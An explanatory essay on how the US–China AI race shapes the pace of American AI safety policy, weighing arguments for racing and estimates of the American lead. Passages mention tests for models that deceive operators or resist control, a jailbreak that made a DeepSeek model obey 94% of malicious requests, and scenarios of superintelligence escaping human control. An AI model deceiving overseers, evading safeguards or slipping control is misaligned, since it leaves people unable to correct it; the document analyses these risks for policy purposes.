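# "Don't let China win": how geopolitical deadlines set the pace of AI safety policy

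## What a geopolitical deadline is and where this one came from

On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the artificial intelligence (AI) industry should slow down or the government should regulate it. Trump answered that the United States was leading China in AI and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

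The question came a day after Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He wrote that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of coordinating swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, lists the rivals who voiced agreement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Trump also disputed the danger, telling reporters that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". But his reply about China concerned only who is ahead, so he could have given it whether the danger was large or small.

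A reply like this puts safety policy under a geopolitical deadline, a time limit set by what a rival country might achieve. The deadline depends on a race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this framing leads to policy. If the decisive aim is to outrun an adversary, then a state should minimize any rule that might slow its own developers. Senator Ted Cruz drew that conclusion in 2025 when he announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and presented innovation, in contrast to "European-style regulations", as the way to beat China. But the framing doesn't always lead to that conclusion. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, responded to Amodei's warning by asking both for "some guardrails" and for the United States to keep its edge over China.

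### Date, order of finish, lead

A geopolitical deadline can be a calendar date, a requirement to finish before a rival, or a lead to be kept. The 2021 *Final Report* of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, contains all three. The commission told the Pentagon to reach "military AI readiness by 2025", told the government to organise itself to win a technology competition with China, and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips.

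When a deadline is a date, anyone can check what happened once it arrives. An order of finish ("before China") has no date. Nobody in Washington knows exactly when a Chinese company will reach a given capability, so nobody can say how long a safety measure may take without losing the race, and any delay can look like the one that loses it. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, usually given in months, and researchers can in principle estimate it. Trump's sentence in Ireland combined two of these forms, a lead to keep and a race that someone wins.

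All of these deadlines turn a safety question into a question of time. A government may want to know, before a new AI model is released, whether it can break into computer networks. The safety questions are what the model can do, how testers would find out, and which result would justify holding it back. Under a deadline, the main question becomes how many days the testing will take. If the deadline is a date, the testing has to finish before it. If it is an order of finish, the worry is that the rival will release something during the testing. If it is a lead, each week of testing reduces the lead. Days are easy to count, but the harm that a test might prevent is uncertain and isn't measured in days. The benefit of a safety measure therefore looks vague next to the precise delay it causes, even when the benefit outweighs the delay.

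This happened fairly visibly in the spring of 2026. In May, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*). Two weeks later he signed a pared-down version. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, singles out the shortening of a voluntary programme of government testing before release, from ninety days to thirty.

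### The models, the tests and the rule-makers

The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Private companies build them. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include the technology group Alibaba and the start-up DeepSeek. According to Sheehan, DeepSeek's flagship model reduced the value of American technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars in early 2025. A president who wants his country to "win AI" therefore depends on firms he doesn't run and that, in September 2026, were partly asking him to slow them down.

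Safety testing means checking a model, during its training or before its release, for dangerous abilities, misuse and loss of control. Testers try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a weapon, look for ways round its safeguards, and watch for signs that it deceives its operators or resists their control. Companies do much of this themselves. Outside groups do some, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body in the Commerce Department called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Sheehan reports that CAISI has technically skilled staff and has worked directly with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models for security risks. How much testers can find depends partly on the testing window, the time they have with a model before its release. A deadline's most direct effect is to shorten that window.

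Three kinds of authority can make rules for these companies in the United States:

- The president can issue executive orders, which direct federal agencies. They are quick to write and quick to undo: Trump revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025.
- Congress can pass statutes, which last longer and can bind companies directly. As of September 2026 it had passed no comprehensive law on AI safety. When the White House wanted to block two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June 2026, over a fear that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards, it had to rely on export-control law, Garekar reports. Congress wrote that law to limit sales of sensitive technology abroad.
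- The fifty states can pass AI laws of their own, and some have done so while Congress has not.

The third of these explains why pre-emption matters so much in this debate. Pre-emption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 Trump called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" regulating the industry, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that his plan could limit some federal funding for states with AI laws that the administration judged "burdensome". Withholding money is a weaker tool than a statute. Later that year he asked Congress to set one national standard, either in the annual defence bill or separately, citing the lead over China, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Only A Single US AI Law Can Stop China*. Pre-emption can accompany strict or lax federal rules, but a pre-emption law with no federal safety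 rules would leave companies with fewer obligations than before.

The European Union instead adopted one comprehensive law, the AI Act of 2024, which applies in every member state and to American companies that offer their models there. This is the kind of regulation Cruz had in mind. China has written a series of narrower binding rules on particular uses of AI.

### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

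The oldest date in the story comes from the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan", which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued on 20 July 2017. It set out three steps: by 2020 China was to keep pace with the advanced countries, by 2025 some of its technologies were to be world-leading, and by 2030 it was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) puts it. The competitive framing is in the plan itself, which presents AI as a new focus of international competition and calls for a first-mover advantage. The plan also says that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

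The 2030 step sets targets for things like the size of the AI industry (more than one trillion yuan for the core, ten trillion with related industries), research centres and trained staff, so it is less of a finishing line than the date suggests. It also includes a timetable for regulation, under which China was to have its first AI laws and ethical norms and the ability to assess AI security by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030.

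The plan's translators warned early against reading it as a single race. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot" with one clear objective but closer to a wish list, mostly about domestic problems such as health costs in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that one nation could lead in AI as a whole, since so many applications depend on local language and data. Their co-author Elsa Kania put more weight on the rivalry and thought China might surpass the United States. Creemers also said it would be a mistake to dismiss the plan as mere paper. Still, the summary "China will lead the world by 2030" leaves out most of the plan's content.

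Four years later, in 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence supplied the American counterpart. It warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. The commission used this deadline chiefly to argue for public investment. It wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, along with more skilled immigration and domestic chip factories. Its programme also included better testing and evaluation at the Defense Department, on the grounds that leaders won't adopt systems they can't trust. The commission rejected the comparison with the space race because AI is many technologies at once.

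Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, set a narrower finish line in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released on 4 June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as humans, could arrive as soon as 2027, and that the first country to then reach superintelligence would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

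In his chapter on China, *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner expected that developers might have to slow down at critical moments, for example by six months, to get more assurance that they could control their systems. He wrote of the chance to "cash in" parts of the lead in this way. Whether they could do so and stay ahead would depend on the size of the lead. A country two years ahead would still be eighteen months ahead after a six-month delay, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. In May 2026 Trump used the lead to argue nearly the opposite, that nothing should get in its way, including a testing programme measured in days. Most of the later argument depends on whether a lead is treated as time that can be used for safety or as a reason not to spend any time on it.

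In November 2024 the idea became an official recommendation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put first on its list of proposals a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members of the commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, voted for the report. The proposed program included multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give their supplies national priority.

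The commission's argument was weak. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but also said that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI could meet the first standard well before the second. In its summary of findings, the commission said that the United States was then ahead in AI models and that China was pursuing many efforts to build advanced ones. It listed Chinese military uses such as unmanned systems and data processing, but no Chinese programme to reach AGI first. On the day the report came out, the freelance journalist who writes the Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare". China may have been racing to build AGI, but the commission proposed a crash programme to compete with it without showing that it was.

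### Two races under one name

"Whoever wins AI" could refer to a country or a company. The United States and China are competing with each other, while companies, mostly American, are competing for customers, researchers and investors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. That actor could be a state or a firm. The paper also cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who sees the actual race to AGI as mainly between companies headquartered in the United States.

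The United States and China may not even be racing toward the same goal. Rapley (2026) compares the American effort to sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

The distinction matters because the two races call for different remedies. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its American rivals, whatever happens in China. A federal rule that held every American developer to the same tests would largely remove that risk, and the competitive disadvantage it created would be mainly against China. No American law can bind Chinese developers in the same way, so slowing the contest between countries takes negotiation. Amodei's September 2026 proposal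 followed this division fairly closely. He said voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and asked for common safety standards among democracies and talks with China.

Much of the public argument treats competition between American companies and competition between countries as the same thing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies that they could slow down whenever they liked and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right about the law, but he ignores what a company loses to its domestic rivals by slowing down first. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta's closest competitors are also American, so a policy that speeds up all of them does not ease the pressure they put on each other.

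## The argument for putting the race first

Politicians usually make the argument in one sentence, which hides how much it assumes. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give the first country to hold it a large and lasting advantage.
2. China is close behind and would misuse that advantage.
3. Safety rules cost time.
4. That time is worth more than the risk the rules would remove.

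If all four claims are true, rules that slow American developers should wait or stay light. But the conclusion depends on all four, so someone who dreads Chinese dominance could still want three weeks of testing if that delay won't change who wins the race.

The fourth premise gets the least defence. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, asserting it outright: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its makers intend. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, who argue for the first two premises at much greater length, don't go that far. Both want a lead partly to have time for safety.

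### Military dominance

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, AI much smarter than the smartest humans, would act as billions of automated scientists and could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The comparison follows from his assumption about speed, since a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 ordinary years if progress ran ten times faster than normal.

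An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that power's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could do this with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He also thought in 2024 that China could compete, because it could build power stations faster than the United States and steal what it needed from poorly guarded American labs.

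In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether being first would make a country dominant. The argument for racing seems to assume that, at some level of capability, an AI can beat one just a level below it. They find it more plausible that dominance takes a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. The winner would then have to be far ahead, and theft makes that hard. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would stop a well-resourced state. Aschenbrenner largely agreed about theft, which is why he wanted the labs locked down. If he is right, better security helps the leader more than extra speed does, because a thief also benefits from the speed.

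Racing can even help the follower advance. Arbel and Tokson point to o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-making machines have kept their leads for decades, which they attribute to factories and manufacturing know-how that are hard to copy.

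Supporters of racing reply that there could be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up the next. A lead of a few months could then grow into a huge gap before rivals had time to copy the leader's advances. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the loop would run so fast, because of diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think its early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies. The military version of the argument is weak unless such a loop runs far and fast, in which case it is fairly strong.

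### Protection from authoritarian power

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the political case that powerful AI may remove a limit on how far dictatorships can reach, which is that they have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. It also argues that the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a model like Claude Mythos Preview if a Chinese lab had been first to build one. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion because it sells frontier models and the proposals would hold back its Chinese competitors.

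The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", but Beijing puts them to use faster in its economy and army and sells cheap AI to much of the world. Anthropic counts the second scenario as a defeat, even though American models still lead, because it expects China to be better at adoption.

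Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which questions seven of the paper's assumptions. His best point is about adoption. China has large cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the rate of American businesses, and he finds that its military uses civilian technology less efficiently than the American military does. If China tends to adopt new technology slowly, a near-tie in models looks much less like a defeat.

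Ding is less convincing on speed. Anthropic says that a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Ding answers that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took far longer to spread, and that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. But none of those technologies could do research. He allows that AI which improves itself might differ, but cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. This shows that adoption involves friction, but it is weak evidence for a delay of ten years or more. He also mocks Anthropic for moving its forecast of transformative AI from 2026–2027 to 2028, but a slip of a year or two doesn't support a delay that long either.

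Ding also objects to considering only two scenarios. He shares the worry about surveillance, but he thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He compares this reasoning to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic.

A separate problem is that an American victory might not protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, would also rather see a democratic United States dominate the world than China or Russia. But a system that could overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, making a coup far easier. Aschenbrenner saw this danger if a dictator controlled the system, and hoped that constitutional traditions would contain it in the United States. But those traditions depend on public argument and time, and a secret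 crash programme allows little of either.

### Economic gain

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asserts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic benefits. Aschenbrenner thought economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, which would make the leader's economy far larger than the others within a decade. Anthropic treats AI adoption at home and sales abroad as two of the four fronts of the competition.

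Being first may not bring lasting profits. Arbel and Tokson note that AI products have few network effects, which keep people on a service because others use it. Customers switch to whatever is cheaper or better, and the top labs change places on the leaderboards every month. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count purely economic competition as a race. A country that comes second in growth still grows and may catch up later, but one whose rival gains a decisive military advantage may never get the chance. The economic argument therefore supports investing in chips and power stations and carefully weighing the cost of each safety rule, but not putting speed ahead of safety as a matter of principle.

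Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also credit supporters of racing with a humanitarian argument, that AI could cure diseases and raise living standards, and that it is better to have those benefits sooner. This is a real reason not to delay, but it doesn't depend on competition with China, because patients benefit from a new drug whichever country's model found it.

### Room to be careful

In the last version of the argument, a lead matters because it gives companies and governments more time. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In its view, a large lead relieves both pressures and makes it easier to engage China on safety. The company adds that Chinese safety practice is worse, noting that as of 2025, three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety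 evaluation results. When CAISI, the federal testing body, used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

This version conflicts with the fourth premise, because a lead does not improve safety if a government never uses any of it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues make a related objection to Aschenbrenner, who assumed that Washington would use its lead to set up a safety regime. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. A lead over China also does not reduce the rivalry among American companies.

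Ding doubts that a large American lead is safer. In ChinAI, he cites a formal model in which extra competitors increase the danger under some conditions and reduce it under others. He also points out that tighter chip controls make cooperation with China harder, and says Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

Racers have a further reason to think that going slower buys little safety. Alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and increasingly need them as research assistants, so a slowdown in AI also slows the work that would make it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two answers:

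- A large part of safety research consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous. The finding is worth little if nobody can then stop the model's development or release, and a race takes away the ability to stop.
- If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before the next replaces it. They reach every level of danger with less safety work done.

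The second answer assumes that a race wouldn't speed up safety research as much as everything else. That seems likely, since competitors would put most of their people and computers into capabilities.

### What the rules cost

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts national security as the test and argues that deregulation fails it. He says the case for deregulation assumes that a brief gain in speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation enough to matter, and that arriving first without safeguards makes a country safer overall. He disputes the first assumption by citing measurements showing that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank quickly in 2024.

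On the second, Abiri collects cases where better-designed regulation took less time. A 1992 change to American drug law set fixed deadlines for reviews and gave reviewers more resources, and the median review of a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the average wait for authorisation by 40%. He concedes that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He also notes that Chinese rules delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months.

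Most of this evidence compares good regulation with bad regulation, whereas the race-first argument compares rules with no rules. A 9.9-month review is a great improvement for a drug company, but it could use up the whole American lead, which Anthropic put at "at least several months" in May 2026. Abiri also offers a survey as early data on AI regulation, but it covered investors' views on digital assets. He does show that the delay a rule causes depends heavily on its design, so nobody can assume that a rule will cause a large delay just because it exists.

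His third target is the fourth premise in another form. Abiri expects light rules to make cyberattacks and disinformation worse in the near term, then to put biological weapons within reach of modestly funded groups, and eventually to produce AI that nobody controls. Racers answer that strength deters, because the stronger country doesn't need to fight and the weaker one would be foolish to. This works against governments, but a terrorist group or an AI system outside human control is much harder to deter. A better reply for racers is that American rules can't stop an attacker from using a Chinese model. Many Chinese labs publish their models for anyone to download, and users can then strip out the safeguards. American rules would still cover the most capable models, as long as American companies build them.

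Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His case therefore depends, like the military version, on whether AI has a threshold at which a short lead becomes permanent.

### What follows if winning really is decisive

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two main assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence would, if true, make a race extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first.

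The first danger is war. If an American project would leave China defenceless, China has reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for Washington to avoid such an attack. Beijing might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and the United States doesn't need to race either. Washington might hide the project, but the data centres, power use and supply chains would reveal it. Or Beijing might hold back because it expects to win the race, which means the race is too close to leave any margin for safety.

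The first of these answers is too hasty. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to start taking AI seriously later, which would be a reason to build a lead now. But an American crash programme is probably the surest way to make Beijing take it seriously. Rendall and colleagues are themselves unsure whether a government would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres is hard to imagine. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

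The argument is stronger for the second danger, loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they argue that the racers' own assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, makes it both worse and more probable. An AI that can defeat any army is a mortal threat to its owner if it stops obeying. And it can only provide a decisive advantage if capabilities jump very fast, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

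To war and loss of control, Rendall and colleagues add a plainer risk, that the United States might race and lose.

### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing reply that if China goes ahead anyway, American restraint lets China get there first and leaves the world facing most of the same dangers. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". Any two governments worried enough to sign one, he argued, would also understand that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and each would expect the other to break the treaty.

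Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyze this argument with a payoff table in which only the order of the numbers matters. They start from the racers' view and revise it in two steps.

| What happens | Racers' view: value to you | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only you race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
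| Only your rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the racers' column, racing scores 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if both had held back. In the last column, racing and restraint score the same against a rival who holds back, but racing still scores higher against a rival who races. These revisions alone don't give a country a reason to hold back.

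Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also rely on the claim that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they don't think any country is in that position. They doubt that China is racing now, and fear that it would start if the United States did. They also consider threats to sabotage a rival's project, but worry that these could escalate to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think a race is so dangerous that each side would prefer to hold back if the other did. Each side would then need only enough confidence that the other was holding back, which imperfect inspections could provide.

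The racers' reply is hard to dismiss if a country must choose between building superintelligence and leaving it to China, but few safety rules force that choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the wish to be faster drive most decisions about AI. A country can avoid racing in this sense, test its models, and still stay ahead.

### Facts and values

Most of these disputes are about facts, though some of the facts will only become clear late. People disagree about how far an intelligence explosion would go, how quickly a follower can copy a leader, how long a given test takes, what the Chinese government intends, and how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligent system. Someone who changed their mind on two or three of these questions could switch sides while keeping the same values.

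The main dispute about values is how to compare Chinese dominance with human extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that the Cold War attitude of "better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, saying it was better to submit to the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Another question is whose interests count, since a government that considers only its own nation may accept a risk that also falls on other countries, which have no say in it.

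Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the decision to race depends on both risk estimates and values. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control and threatening human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US government considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

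The answer also depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with human extinction. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, and let extinction count as 1 and Chinese dominance as *d*. Building then has an expected harm of 0.10. Holding back leaves a 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence, so its expected harm is 0.20 × (0.10 + 0.90*d*), or 0.02 + 0.18*d*, which is larger than 0.10 only if *d* is above about 0.44. On these odds, racing makes sense only to someone who thinks Chinese dominance is at least nearly half as bad as extinction. The odds matter just as much as this judgment. If an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, holding back would be the better choice even for someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad.

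## How long the American lead is and how much of it safety rules would use

Whether safety rules would lose the United States its lead depends on how long the lead is and how much delay the rules cause. Most of the careful estimates from 2026 put the lead at four to eight months. The rules that American governments have adopted so far take up between almost none of it and about a month. Even a month can matter a great deal if the delay repeats and adds up, which depends on what the rule delays.

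### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of this index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, though the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026) got a similar result with its own tests. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by April 2026, about eight months behind. CAISI borrows its method, item response theory, from school exams: it treats models as students and tasks as questions. It assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

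p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

and looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. It can then look for the earlier American model that had the same capability and count the months between the two releases. V4 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, then about eight months old. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, which works out at about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

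The choice of tests can change the answer by months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked only about two months behind, though DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) pointed out. In CAISI's three sets of mathematics problems, V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so companies can't train for it, and CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance. That makes eight months more believable than two, though a handful of tests account for most of the gap.

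The smallest-sounding figure is from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. Nobody can convert these percentages into months without knowing how hard the tests were. Two models that both score 96% in mathematics look equal, even if one is far better at harder work.

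The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from December overall, a lag of six months, and one from February in hacking skills, a lag of four months. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found leading Chinese models trailing by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

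Then, on 16 July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) measured the gap on two indexes. It was about a month and a half on the testing company Artificial Analysis' index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's broader index, using preliminary scores.

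China had roughly caught up in some kinds of coding, but government testers found it still clearly behind in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that let an intruder run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 managed none.

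Chinese companies released only smaller, faster models for more than two months while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released flagships, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary. Moonshot ended the lull on 24 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis ranked fourth in the world and expected to cut the gap between open and closed models to three points. By early December the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models may explain part of the difference. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

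Seven months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead at the end of 2026, but it could easily be off by three months either way.

### What the estimates leave out

These estimates mostly measure how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. A policymaker needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which can be longer. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the first measure, but Chinese companies would need roughly nine to eleven months from the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 to match it.

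Testers outside the companies also mostly see only released models. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before any outside customer did. Chinese companies hold models back too, but scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing hides about another month of the American lead from public rankings.

The gap between open and closed models is an imperfect measure of the American lead over China. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and some American companies publish theirs.

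Epoch AI's figures also suggest that the amount of progress a month represents can change quickly. The average gap in that comparison was eight points. By Epoch's count, the leading models had gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months, not four. The most likely explanation is that American progress sped up in early 2026.

The American advantage is larger than the seven-month gap in model quality suggests, counting how many copies of a model each country can run. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If two countries had equally good models, the one with seven times as much computing power could put far more copies to work on research, hacking or military planning.

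### How many days the rules take

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. Complying with these laws takes staff time, but neither sets a waiting period before release or makes a company stop training.

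The New York legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A ban like that has no fixed length, because it lasts until the company has dealt with the danger. Hochul signed the law on terms that brought it much closer to California's.

The closest thing to a federal waiting period is the voluntary thirty-day testing programme in Trump's 2026 order. Thirty days is about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and the original ninety days would have been about three sevenths.

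One round of testing takes roughly 30 days. CAISI finished its full assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model came out. It covered general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards. The first results on Kimi K3 came out after seven days, but the testers had looked only at hacking and called the findings preliminary. Both tests took place after release, so nobody had to fix a model and test it again. Testing before release would take longer if it found a serious danger, but that danger would be the reason for the delay.

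All these delays postpone a model's release. While outsiders test the model, its developer can keep training the next one and use the finished model in its own research. Anthropic chose a similar delay in 2026. It had Mythos Preview in February, gave it to selected partners in April, and sold a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone only in June. The wait from February to June was three and a half months, half of a seven-month lead, but Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview throughout.

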